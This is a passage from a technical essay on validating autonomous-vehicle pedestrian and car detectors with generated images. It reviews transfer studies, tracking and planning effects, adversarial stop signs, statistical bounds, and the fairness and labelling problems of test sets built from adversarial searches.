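For cars, *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) compared generated scenes with real pictures. Its method, BEV2EGO, starts with an overhead map of a crossroads, on which software places two cars with chosen positions, angles, types, sizes and colours. The method uses camera geometry to convert the map into the view from a vehicle. Because the cars are flat pictures, not 3D models, it must also calculate the angle from which the camera would see each one, which changes when a car moves sideways. A generative model then generates the surroundings, following a mask that marks the road.

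They made 1,200 scenes with nine images of each. For every image $x_j$, they took the detector's highest confidence in "car" among the boxes $b_k$ that fit the car well enough, and scored the scene as

$$1 - \operatorname*{median}_{j}\ \max_{k}\ p(\text{car} \mid x_j, b_k).$$

A score near 0 means the detector confidently finds the car in most of the nine images. The median removes the effect of one badly painted image, but not the effect of a trace that the generator leaves in all nine. The table compares the average score, as a percentage at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with the detectors' average precision on a standard set of everyday photographs.

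| Detector | Average precision (higher is better) | Score on generated scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 |

The three detectors that perform best on photographs rank in reverse order on the generated scenes. Boreiko and colleagues take this as a reason to test detectors on difficult subgroups as well as on average. Image size may also have contributed to the reversal, since YOLOv5x6 was trained on images 1,280 pixels wide and the generated examples in the paper are at most 512. The researchers also found failures that depended on small details. In one scene, YOLOv5n's confidence in a partly hidden blue car fell from 32 per cent to zero when the car in front covered slightly more of it.

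To test whether such results hold for real images, the researchers needed photographs that matched the generated scenes, but no such set existed. They took photographs of cars, cut the cars out and slid one over another by varying amounts, producing 600 pictures with six backgrounds. The scores on these pictures and on the generated scenes that showed cars from the side had an average rank correlation of 0.91.

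A rank correlation compares only the order of the results:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items. Boreiko and colleagues averaged the coefficient over degrees of occlusion, so they were apparently ranking detectors at each degree. With five detectors, swapping two neighbours gives $\rho = 0.9$, so 0.91 would mean that the two orders were nearly the same.

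This is encouraging, but the check covers only cars seen from the side and varies only the amount of occlusion. The "real" pictures are composites, and their pasted edges may be artefacts too. The coefficient also does not reflect the size of the scores. If five detectors missed 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of generated cars and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent of real ones, $\rho$ would be 1. An authority could use such a result to decide that hidden objects deserve more testing, but not to calculate a miss rate on the road from the miss rate on generated images.

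### Weak scenes seen from the air

Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, used generated images to decide which real data to collect for vehicle detection in aerial photographs. They produced 5,453 images covering 304 combinations of scene type, season and weather. Two models proposed 53,885 vehicle boxes, and a human annotator approved 58.5 per cent of them. The researchers trained three detectors on each of three real datasets and tested the nine resulting models on the generated images.

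Panev and colleagues called a scene type weak for a model if the model's average precision on it was more than one percentage point below its overall result. Urban scenes were weak for all nine models, industrial scenes for seven and desert scenes for two. The researchers then collected about 2,000 real aerial photographs of each type, from Miami, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and retrained each model with added photographs of its weak scene types. Average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose noticeably for eight of the nine models. The largest gain was 13.4 points, from 81.6 to 95.0.

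Panev and colleagues conclude that the weak scene types in generated images closely match real weaknesses. Training on real photographs of cities helped a detector find vehicles in generated pictures of cities, so the two must have something useful in common. But this result doesn't show how often the original detectors failed in real cities. Panev and colleagues could have tested that directly by scoring those detectors on the photographs from Miami, Los Angeles and Phoenix before using the photographs for training.

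The agreement among the nine models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all nine were tested on the same generated images. If the generator depicted crowded car parks badly, every model would do poorly on them. Two of the training sets consist largely of rural and residential scenes, so models trained on them would be expected to do worse on urban scenes. In the third, urban scenes are one of the two most common types, yet models trained on it also did poorly on them. That could mean cities are hard even for a detector trained on many of them, or that the generated cities are flawed.

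As a comparison, Panev and colleagues added the same number of randomly chosen images to one training set. These often made two of the detectors worse, whereas the targeted photographs raised one detector's result on urban scenes by 11.7 points. However, the random images came from another aerial dataset and a collection of ordinary, non-aerial photographs. Random aerial photographs from the same three cities would have been a fairer comparison.

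Engineers testing road cameras can use the study's procedure of generating varied scenes, finding those where the model performs poorly, and then collecting real data for them. The study's own list of weak scenes doesn't apply to roads, however. Seen from directly above, a car is always about 40 by 16 pixels and no parked van hides what is behind it, whereas on a road, objects change size as the vehicle approaches and can block one another from view. The aerial images also had neutral daylight by default and no labelled pedestrians, so they provide no evidence about detecting a woman at dusk.

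### Whether the same objects cause the failures

A detector can have the same average score on generated images and real photographs but fail on entirely different objects in each. The next table shows a detector's results for four pedestrians in generated images and in matching photographs. Each number is the IoU between the detector's best box and the correct one, and a pedestrian counts as found at 0.5 or more.

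| Pedestrian | Generated | Real | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a van | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| At a crossing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Beside a tree | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| On a kerb | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The detector finds two of the four pedestrians in each set, so both averages are 0.5. But the two it misses in the generated images are the two it finds in the photographs. An engineer who tried to improve the detector for people behind vans would be working on a fault that doesn't occur in the matching photographs.

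Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, propose a measure that detects this. For $N$ matched objects, it is

$$\mathrm{IPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mathrm{IoU}_i^{\text{real}} - \mathrm{IoU}_i^{\text{synthetic}}\right|.$$

In the example it is 0.7. It would be 0 if the detector performed the same on both versions of every object, even if it did badly on the hard ones.

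Chen and Negrut tested the measure on photographs of a simulated lunar landscape, paired with computer-rendered copies. The copies didn't line up exactly with the photographs, and shadows in the photographs hid some rocks that were visible in the copies. Software therefore matched the rocks by finding the shift, rotation and stretch that brought the centres of their boxes closest together. The researchers compared two ways of calculating how the ground reflects light. With a detector trained on real photographs, the IPD was 0.2256 for one method and 0.3152 for the other, so the detector treated the first method's rocks more like real ones.

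The IPD depends on the detector used to calculate it. Detectors trained on rendered images gave IPDs of only 0.0511 and 0.0261 between the two kinds of rendering, so the difference barely affected them, though it clearly affected the detector trained on photographs. A tester should therefore calculate the IPD with the detector that is up for approval.

IPD alone doesn't measure how often the detector misses pedestrians. If a pedestrian's IoU is 0.48 in one image and 0.52 in the other, the detector misses the pedestrian in the first and finds them in the second, although the difference is only 0.04. With values of 0.55 and 0.95, the detector finds the pedestrian in both images, even though the difference is 0.4. A road test would need the IPD together with a count of how many pedestrians the detector missed in both versions, in one or in neither. The lunar images contain no traffic and came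 from a renderer instead of a generative model, so 0.2256 is not a target for road scenes.

It is also hard to say whether 0.2256 is large, because a detector can draw different boxes on two photographs of the same rock. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, note that even small differences in starting conditions can change a detector's output, and recommend comparing real images with each other to get a baseline. If two photographs of the same street, taken seconds apart, give an IPD of 0.2, then 0.23 between a photograph and a generated copy is nearly as good as anyone could expect.

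Elmquist and colleagues also developed a comparison that needs no exact pairs, and tested it with traffic cones and a small model vehicle. For each cone, they look for others with similar surroundings in both the real and the simulated set. Surroundings count as similar if their labelled boxes cover mostly the same parts of a patch centred on the cone. They compare the distributions of IoU in the two groups using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the values in one group would have to shift to match the other.

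For two groups of equal size, the distance is the average difference between the two lists after both are sorted. In the table of pedestrians, both sorted lists are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, so if the four surroundings counted as similar, the distance would be 0 even though the IPD is 0.7. The unpaired method can show that a kind of scene is about equally hard in both sets, but not that a particular miss would happen again.

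### Generated pedestrians

The evidence for agreement in trend comes from vehicles, which keep their shape as they move. Generators have more trouble drawing people, who bend, turn round and carry things. In *Can Image-To-Video Models Simulate Pedestrian Dynamics?* (2025), Appelle and Lynch gave video generators single frames from real recordings of crowds and had the generators continue the scene. The videos looked natural at first glance, but FairMOT, a standard program for detecting and tracking pedestrians, frequently missed people in them.

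Appelle and Lynch suggest two reasons why FairMOT missed some generated pedestrians. The generators draw people differently from the real footage FairMOT was trained on, and FairMOT also misses some people in real footage. They give no miss rate for generated or real footage, so the size of the effect is unknown. The camera looked down on the crowds at low resolution, which made detection harder. Some generated pedestrians also vanished between frames, so the tracker was right to lose them. Appelle and Lynch report that FairMOT detected people more reliably in footage from better video models. This fits the idea that the generator causes some of the misses, and it suggests that this share may shrink as generators improve.

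A generated pedestrian can also be clearly visible but not match the one in the original scene. In *BodyBridge* (2026), Azer and Flohr converted simulated driving scenes into realistic video and checked whether people kept their pose. They ran a pose estimator on the videos and counted a joint as correct if it was within half a torso length of its position in the simulator. For people less than 15 metres away, 66.6 per cent of joints were correct with a generator guided by scene depth, and 81.2 per cent with their own version, which also received a map of each person's body.

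The estimator also makes mistakes, so the researchers ran it on the original simulator images and subtracted the failures it produced there. For one version of the generator, about 71 per cent of the remaining close-range failures involved a reversed body, mixed-up limbs or people merging. A labeller would probably still call such a figure a pedestrian. But if a woman faces a van in the simulator and faces the road in the generated video, a tester who stages the simulator scene will not reproduce the image that the detector got wrong.

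Azer and Flohr then added about 900 generated frames to the training data of a pedestrian detector and tested it on real street photographs from KITTI. They repeated this with nine versions of the same frames, which differed only in how the generator had drawn them. Versions that preserved people's poses better tended to produce better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The best version had roughly no effect on average precision, and the others lowered it by 0.010 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the experiment was about training, it doesn't measure how many failures on generated images also occur on real roads. But flaws in generated people can evidently affect how well a detector performs on real people, which is a reason to doubt that good results for cars also hold for pedestrians.

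### From a missed frame to a collision

Even a miss that transfers to a real photograph may not affect the vehicle. A camera records many frames a second, a tracker links detections over time, and a planner decides how to drive. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) connected these steps in a driving simulator. Their tracker accepts an object after one detection and, if the detector loses the object, keeps predicting its position for up to a second.

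A tracker like that hides scattered misses. Suppose a detector works at ten frames a second and misses the woman in 20 frames out of 100. The tracker fills each gap if the detector misses every fifth frame, but if it misses 20 frames in a row, the vehicle loses track of her for about a second. The miss rate is 20 per cent in both cases, so Sadeghi and colleagues also used a score that penalises the longest continuous gap.

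The tracker cannot help before the first detection, because it has no earlier position to work from. This is dangerous when somebody comes into view from behind a van. Feifel and colleagues estimated a braking distance of about 22 metres at 30 km/h, a speed at which a vehicle covers 8.3 metres a second. If the woman becomes visible at 35 metres, the detector has roughly a second and a half, or about 15 frames, to find her before the vehicle must brake. At 24 metres, it has about a quarter of a second, so missing the first three frames leaves too little distance to stop. The tracker also predicts an object's position from its past motion, so if she starts walking during a gap in detections, it will still place her behind the van.

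Whether a perception error causes a crash also depends on how the planner uses the information it receives. Sadeghi and colleagues deleted each of the other cars in turn from the planner's input and noted which deletions caused a collision. For those cars, they searched for the shortest gap in detection that still caused a collision. They then restored further detections at random, as long as the vehicle still crashed. In several urban and motorway scenarios, and for two planners, they found cases where perception scored highly on standard measures but its errors led the planner to fail.

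They chose these errors by search and injected them directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a detector would make them on a road. They also found that the errors were isolated, which suggests that a slightly different pattern of misses would often have been harmless. But an authority can't assume that a detector with a good average score makes only harmless mistakes. The authority could borrow the method by recording exactly when a detector misses the woman during a real approach and inserting those misses into a simulation to see whether the vehicle would hit her.

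Lidar or radar may also detect what the camera misses. Many systems combine camera and lidar data before detecting anything, so the tester has to examine the combined output. If that output includes the woman, a miss by the camera's own detector shows only that the vehicle depends on its other sensors in that scene.

### The stop signs of 2017

Viewing distance once seemed a reason to dismiss the problem of adversarial images. In the 2017 paper *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues altered pictures of stop signs with patterns designed to fool neural networks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They considered these distances equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away. The table gives the percentage of signs that the same detector found.

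| Printed signs | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unaltered signs | 65% | 28% |
| The same signs, repeatedly altered to fool the detector | 29% | 27% |
| 30 other unaltered signs | 67% | 30% |
| The same 30, altered in one step to fool a sign classifier | 47% | 7% |

The pattern in the second row worked at close range but had almost no effect further away, because the camera could no longer resolve its fine detail. Lu and colleagues concluded that a moving car would recognise an altered sign in most frames. There was already reason to doubt that conclusion in the last row, where a coarser pattern reduced detection more at the greater distance, even though the researchers had designed it for a different network. The 7 per cent figure is rough because it represents two of only 30 signs.

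Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most distances and angles. Researchers have since carried out attacks in the physical world, and in 2023 Sadeghi and colleagues cited 13 papers on them, three of them about autonomous vehicles. The reassurance in the 2017 title is therefore out of date, although Lu and colleagues were right that a test from a single distance proves little.

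The experiment also shows why testers need a real scene rather than a photograph of a printed generated image. Printing and photographing the image might blur away the generator's traces, but it changes too much else for the result to be informative. When Lu and colleagues printed and photographed closely cropped, unaltered signs, the detection rate rose from 11 per cent on the digital pictures to 65 per cent on the photographs taken at 0.5 metres, perhaps because the signs now had a contrasting background.

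### Confirming a sample of failures

None of these studies used real people and vehicles to recreate failures that a search had found in generated road images. An authority could do this for a sample of those failures.

1. Draw the sample at random from the failures that the sorting procedure classed as genuine detector errors. Add an equal number of generated images from the same kinds of scene in which the detector found the pedestrian.
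2. Write down what has to match, including distance, the part of the body that is hidden, pose, clothing, light, and the type and colour of the van. Fix the detector's version and confidence threshold.
3. Stage each scene on a closed road with the vehicle's own camera. Use an actor for photographs from a stationary vehicle and a dummy for moving approaches, after checking that the detector responds to both in the same way.
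4. Take at least ten photographs of each scene, moving the camera or the actor slightly between them. Count a failure as confirmed if the detector misses the pedestrian in most of them. The variation among the photographs also supplies the real-against-real baseline for the IPD.
5. For every failure that doesn't recur, make neutral copies of the staged photographs, as in the sorting procedure. If the detector misses the woman only in the copies, the generator's traces are the likely cause.
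6. For every confirmed failure, drive towards the scene with all sensors running, and record when the vehicle first detects the pedestrian and whether it could stop.

Scenes from the second group in step 1 are essential, because a detector might miss half the real pedestrians in dusk scenes like these. Here is an invented result for 30 scenes of each kind.

| Result on the generated image | Missed in most photographs | Found in most photographs |
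|---|---|---|
| Missed | 18 | 12 |
| Found | 3 | 27 |

The detector misses the real pedestrian in 60 per cent of the scenes where it had missed the generated one (95 per cent confidence interval 41 to 77 per cent), and in 10 per cent of the other scenes (interval 2 to 27 per cent). The generated images therefore predict which real scenes are difficult for the detector. If it had also missed the real pedestrian in about half of the other scenes, the same 18 confirmed failures would show only that the detector is poor at dusk, which a tester could have learned from ordinary photographs.

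Some of the 12 unconfirmed failures may be real. Suppose step 5 traces seven of them to the generator. In the other five, the staged scene may lack whatever caused the miss, such as a reflection on the van that nobody wrote down. The tester should list these five as unconfirmed and restage any dangerous scenes to match the generated images more closely.

Some scenes, such as a child running between cars in heavy snow, are too rare or too risky to stage. The tester can instead search recorded traffic for pedestrians with similar surroundings, as Elmquist and colleagues did for cones, and compare how often the detector misses them there and in the generated images. People have to label the recordings again, because the original annotators may have overlooked the same half-hidden pedestrians as the detector. Similar miss rates can confirm that this type of scene is hard, but not that the individual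 failure would occur on a real road.

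## What results on selected images prove about a detector

In the earlier example, real photographs of staged scenes confirmed 18 failures. The manufacturer might reply that its vehicles pass thousands of pedestrians a day, and that 18 misses in scenes picked for their difficulty prove little. The strength of that reply depends on what the manufacturer has claimed about the detector.

### Claims that a single failure refutes

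If the manufacturer claims that the detector finds every pedestrian within 22 metres whose upper body is visible, one confirmed miss of the woman behind the van refutes the claim. It doesn't matter that such scenes are rare or that engineers tried 10,000 images before finding this one, because the claim covers every such pedestrian.

Selected images can also disprove a claim that some feature, such as the colour of the van, makes no difference. If the detector reliably misses the woman only when the van is blue, the claim is false, whatever the detector's average score.

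A claim about a rate is much harder to refute. A manufacturer that promises fewer than one miss per 1,000 such pedestrians allows for almost 100 misses in 100,000 encounters, and the misses in the 18 staged scenes could all be among them. The authority would need to estimate how often the detector misses people, which it can't do from a collection of failures found by searching for them.

The manufacturer can also try to defend a universal claim by narrowing it, for example by excluding pedestrians behind blue vans. An authority has good reason to refuse, since a vehicle can't turn back whenever it sees a blue van. Even if the vehicle can respect the exclusion, for example by not driving in heavy snow, the authority should run a new search for failures within the narrower claim. Otherwise the manufacturer could maintain the claim by excluding each failure after somebody finds it.

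### Why a selected set gives no road failure rate

Suppose hidden pedestrians at dusk make up 60 per cent of a test set but only 0.5 per cent of the pedestrians that vehicles encounter on the road. The detector misses 10 per cent of them and 0.2 per cent of everybody else. Its miss rate on the test set is

$$0.60 \times 10\% + 0.40 \times 0.2\% = 6.08\%,$$

and its miss rate on the road is

$$0.005 \times 10\% + 0.995 \times 0.2\% = 0.249\%.$$

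The test score is about 24 times the road rate, even though every label is right and every miss is genuine. The test's designers chose the 60 per cent to see many difficult cases, and the score mostly reflects that choice.

The mix of images can also affect which of two detectors looks better. In the next table, detector B misses half as many hidden pedestrians at dusk as detector A, but twice as many other people.

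| Detector | Hidden at dusk | Everybody else | Whole test set | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.2% | 6.08% | 0.249% |
| B | 5% | 0.4% | 3.16% | 0.423% |

B does better on the test set but worse on the road. That doesn't settle which detector an authority should prefer, because the road rate counts every miss equally, and missing a pedestrian behind a van may be more likely to end in a collision. With these numbers, B becomes the safer detector once missing a hidden pedestrian at dusk counts about eight times as much as any other miss. An authority can leave that weighting open by reporting the two groups separately instead of giving only an average, which fixes the weighting in advance.

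Even the 10 per cent is meaningful only if the testers chose the dusk images without looking at the detector's answers. If the images came from a search for failures, the miss rate within the group depends on how long the search ran and how many images the engineers discarded because the detector got them right.

### Weighting the results by what vehicles meet

Statisticians have a standard correction for a sample with the wrong mix, called importance weighting. For $n$ test images it estimates the road miss rate as

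$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, m(x_i),$$

where $m(x_i)$ is 1 if the detector missed the pedestrian in image $x_i$ and 0 if it found her. The weight is the ratio of $p$, how common such an image is on the road, to $q$, how common it is in the test set. In the example, a hidden pedestrian at dusk has a weight of 0.005/0.60, or about 0.008, and anybody else has a weight of 0.995/0.40, or about 2.5.

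The correction gives the right answer on average, but a selected set has few images of ordinary pedestrians, who carry most of the weight in the estimate. In a set of 1,000, detector A misses about 60 of the 600 hidden pedestrians, which adds only 0.05 percentage points to the estimated road rate. It would miss 0.8 of the 400 ordinary pedestrians on average. The estimate is 0.05 per cent if it misses none of them and 0.55 per cent if it misses two. To measure a miss rate of 0.2 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points, the tester would need about 7,700 images of ordinary pedestrians, which recorded traffic can supply without a generator.

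The weights are also uncertain. Estimating $p$ requires counting how often vehicles pass half-hidden pedestrians at dusk, which differs between cities and seasons, and annotators may overlook some of these pedestrians. If the true share is 2 per cent instead of 0.5, detector A's road rate rises from 0.249 to 0.396 per cent. The groups must also be fine enough. If half the vans in the test set are blue but few on the road are, a single weight for "hidden at dusk" does not correct that mismatch.

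For images from an adversarial search, the bigger problem is $q$, the probability that the search would produce this particular image. When the search adjusts each image based on the detector's last output, $q$ can rarely be calculated.

Even a perfect generator of failures would not solve this. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a diffusion model to produce sequences of sensor errors that make a simulated car collide with another vehicle at a crossroads. They want each sequence $\epsilon$ to appear as often as it would among real collisions, so their target is

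$$p(\epsilon \mid \text{collision}) \propto p(\text{collision} \mid \epsilon)\, p(\epsilon).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the two sides are equal apart from a constant factor, which here is one divided by the overall collision rate. A generator could therefore match the target exactly and still leave the rate unknown. In the weighting formula, every failure from such a generator would have a weight equal to the rate the tester wanted to find.

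To estimate the rates themselves, Wang and colleagues ran ordinary random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks.

| Where the other vehicle came from | Simulations | Collisions | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own road | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 1.45 |
| The road on the left | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 21.7 |
| The road on the right | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 92.5 |
| The road opposite | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 757 |

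Here too, the overall collision rate depends heavily on how often the other vehicle comes from each road. If it is equally likely to come from any of them, the car collides about 218 times per million runs. If it comes from the car's own road 97 per cent of the time and from each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the car collides about 10 times per million runs. The researchers set the sensor noise high enough to get a reasonable number of collisions, so these rates are not forecasts for a real car. Applicants for approval usually have a new design, and the researchers point out that importance sampling requires extensive knowledge of how a system operates in the real world, which may not exist for a new design.

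### What a clean pass shows

A clean pass limits a detector's miss rate $r$ in the same way that a run of correct labels limits a panel's error rate. The chance of passing $n$ independent images, $(1-r)^n$, falls to 5 per cent when $rn$ reaches about 3, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that

$$r \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a detector misses nothing in 3,000 images, the result supports an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on its miss rate. To support a limit of one miss in 100,000 images, the detector would have to process 300,000 images without a miss.

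A rule that allows no misses also often fails good detectors. The next table shows three rules that each support a miss-rate limit of 0.1 per cent, and how often a detector with one fifth of that miss rate would pass each.

| Misses allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

A rule that allows a couple of misses requires more images but rejects fewer good detectors. The authority has to choose the rule before the test, because the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds if it adds images after a disappointing result. It also has to check the labels of apparent misses before counting them, since a single faulty label could fail a detector under a rule that allows no misses.

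The bound applies only to the process that supplied the images. If a detector misses nothing in 3,000 images sampled at random from a generator's dusk scenes with parked vans, the result bounds its miss rate on such scenes from that generator. The bound for real streets could be higher or lower, depending on how well results on generated images transfer to real ones. A random sample of recorded encounters supports a claim about the roads and months in the recordings. Neither sample supports a claim about conditions it doesn't cover, such as snow.

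An adversarial search that finds nothing does not put a bound on the detector's failure rate, however many images it tried, because each attempt starts from the last one and so the attempts are not independent draws. The search may also never have varied the feature that the detector wrongly relies on. One way to measure how well a search finds faults is to plant some in copies of the detector, as Dunn and colleagues did with classifiers. If the search finds 19 of 20 planted faults and then nothing in the original detector, the authority has some reason to think that faults of those kinds are absent.

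### Thirty variants of one scene

A tester who generates 30 variants of each of 100 street scenes has 3,000 images, but not 3,000 independent ones. If the detector finds the woman in one picture, it will probably find her again after somebody changes the colour of a distant tree. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent images is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

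where $m$ is the number of variants per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same scene. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 194, and a clean pass bounds the miss rate at 1.5 per cent instead of 0.1.

If the detector misses nothing, the tester can't estimate $\rho$, because there are no misses to correlate. It is safer to count scenes. If the detector passes every variant of 100 independently chosen scenes, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would fail on at least one variant in no more than 3 per cent of such scenes. Its miss rate over all the variants can't be higher than that.

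Mozumder and colleagues found no violations in 4,000 driving images with edited backgrounds. If the images were independent, this would put an upper bound of 0.075 per cent on the violation rate. But they came from at most 400 starting pictures, each edited ten times, so 0.75 per cent is a more defensible bound. Even that bound applies only to pictures that the driving model had handled correctly before the edit.

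A search that returns 500 images the detector gets wrong may have found the same fault 500 times, especially if it kept making small changes to the first one. Engineers should therefore report the number of separate starting scenes along with the number of failures and, where they can tell, the number of separate causes.

### Images that are hard for only one detector

Suppose two detectors each miss 2 per cent of hidden pedestrians, and their misses are independent. If a tester builds a set from the first detector's failures, the first misses every pedestrian in it and the second misses 2 per cent, although neither detector is better.

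Real models fall somewhere between this case and complete overlap. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, other classifiers correctly classified most of the images that fooled the attacked classifier. But *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) reports that failures found on one ResNet-50 classifier recurred widely (78 per cent) in others of the same architecture, and to a large extent in a different architecture. The results may differ because Song and colleagues followed the gradient of a single classifier, which tends to find errors peculiar to that classifier.

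*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines the fairness problem in tests of language models. The researchers took four sets of language questions and filtered them with 18 models in turn. For each filtering model, or adversary, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions, removed every question that most of these classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process on the remainder. They then tested all the models on the questions that were left.

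Filtering with stronger adversaries left questions that were harder for nearly every model. On one task, where most models had scored between 80 and 90 per cent, filtering with one of the strongest adversaries left no model above 45 per cent. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. On two tasks, the scores bunched between 35 and 45 per cent, so a handful of questions could move a model several places. Models that shared a base with the adversary did especially badly. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended most on the least certain answers.

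Phang and colleagues studied language, and they don't conclude that adversarial test sets are useless. But their results imply fairly directly that if an approval authority builds its images with one manufacturer's detector, that manufacturer and any competitor that uses the same underlying network will face a harder test than the others.

A test set also becomes less reliable once an authority publishes it, because a manufacturer can add the images to its training data and pass without improving detection on any other street. Even if no manufacturer does this deliberately, contamination is hard to avoid when a benchmark is openly available online, as *What's in Common?* (2025) notes in presenting a set of image questions for multimodal models. Generated images make it cheaper to replace a set that has leaked. But the generated images in that study were generally harder for the models than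 the real ones, possibly because of unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. A replacement set may therefore be harder or easier than the one before it. An authority could run the same few reference detectors on both sets and adjust the pass mark if the scores differ.

### Hidden, fresh and pooled test sets

An authority could keep one set of images secret and use it for every applicant, run a new search against each applicant's detector, or pool failures from several detectors.

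| Design | Comparable between applicants | Risk of tailoring | Searches for this detector's own faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hidden set | Yes, if no applicant's detector helped to select it | Grows with each submission | No |
| Fresh search | Only roughly | Low | Yes |
| Pooled set | Yes, after a correction for contributors | Grows with each submission | Partly |

Every result reveals a little about the hidden set, and repeated submissions make a lucky pass more likely. A detector with a true miss rate of 2 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of passing a test that allows no more than 15 misses on 1,000 images. If the manufacturer submits ten slightly different versions and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 80 per cent. Similar versions would tend to get similar results, which lowers that chance, but the authority still needs to limit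 the number of submissions. It should also avoid naming the failed images, although this conflicts with the manufacturer's right to contest them. A workable compromise is to disclose an image when a manufacturer appeals against it and then retire it from the set.

A fresh search is best suited to refutation, because it looks for faults in the detector that will be on the road and the manufacturer can't train on the images in advance. Using one to compare applicants is harder. If the search finds 40 confirmed failures in one detector and 20 in another after the same number of attempts, the second detector may be better, or the search may be better at finding the first one's faults. A manufacturer could also make its detector's gradients uninformative, so that a search relying on them misses faults that remain. The authority can reduce both problems by giving every applicant the same search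 budget and using several kinds of search, including some that use only the detector's output.

Pooling failures from several detectors spreads the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it. Suppose five manufacturers' detectors each contribute 200 failures, and every detector misses 15 per cent of the images it didn't contribute. A contributor misses its own 200 images and another 120, or 32 per cent of the set, while a newcomer misses 15 per cent. Scoring each contributor only on the other 800 images lowers its miss rate to 15 per cent, the same as the newcomer's.

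The authority could instead keep only the images that several detectors all miss. *ImageNet-D* (2024) does this with classifiers to build a test set of images from a diffusion model. The paper compares sets built from the shared failures of one to eight models, using three other models that played no part in the selection. These three did worse as the number of selecting models rose, although the decline slowed after four. Images that several models miss can therefore be difficult for a new model too, as a common test requires.

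Selecting images that every model fails also selects mislabelled images, because a good model will fail any image whose label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled. Overall, 11.1 per cent of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 of his main classifiers got wrong, 61 per cent had wrong labels, and only 11 per cent were clear single-object images on which every model had truly failed. He also applied the selection rule of *ImageNet-D*, which requires four models to fail, to these photographs, and 41.4 per cent of the selected images had wrong labels. This figure does not apply to the released *ImageNet-D* set, because people checked its images after selection.

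Checks by people seem to help. For ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier got wrong, human annotators had picked out clear pictures of single objects, and Guo estimates that about 10 per cent of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. For ImageNet-Hard, he found that about a third of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the answers changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. Such errors therefore matter little for ranking models, but an authority that holds individual failures against a detector would have to discard the mislabelled images. Guo advises test builders to replay their selection rule on images with known labels and publish the error rate. An approval authority could do the same before it adopts a pooled set.

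### Proofs about everything a generator can draw

All these tests examine a finite number of images. Researchers have also tried to prove statements about every image that a generator can make from a region of its latent space, which is an infinite set. They join the generator and the model under test into one network, feed in the whole region instead of a single point, and calculate bounds on the output. A verification tool then returns a proof that the model is right throughout the region, a counterexample, or no decision.

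A toy example shows how the bounds work. A generator has one latent number $z$, from 0 for daylight to 1 for dusk, and draws two pixels, a road pixel with brightness $0.9 - 0.5z$ and a pedestrian pixel with brightness $0.6 - 0.5z$. The model reports a pedestrian if the road is more than 0.2 brighter than the pedestrian. The difference is always 0.3, so the model never misses.

The simplest calculation bounds each pixel separately. Over the whole range of $z$, the road lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and the pedestrian between 0.1 and 0.6, so the difference could apparently be as low as $-0.2$. The proof fails because the calculation doesn't account for both pixels darkening together. Cutting the range into six equal parts fixes this. Within each part, the difference is at least $0.3 - 0.5/6$, or about 0.217, and the six proofs together cover the whole range. But with ten latent numbers that each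 need six parts, there would be more than 60 million cells to check.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied this idea to a network that estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marker. They trained a small generator to draw the view from any distance $d$ and angle $\theta$, divided these positions into 400 cells, and tried to prove for each cell $B$ that

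$$|P(G(d,\theta)) - d| < 0.25 \quad \text{for every } (d,\theta) \text{ in } B,$$

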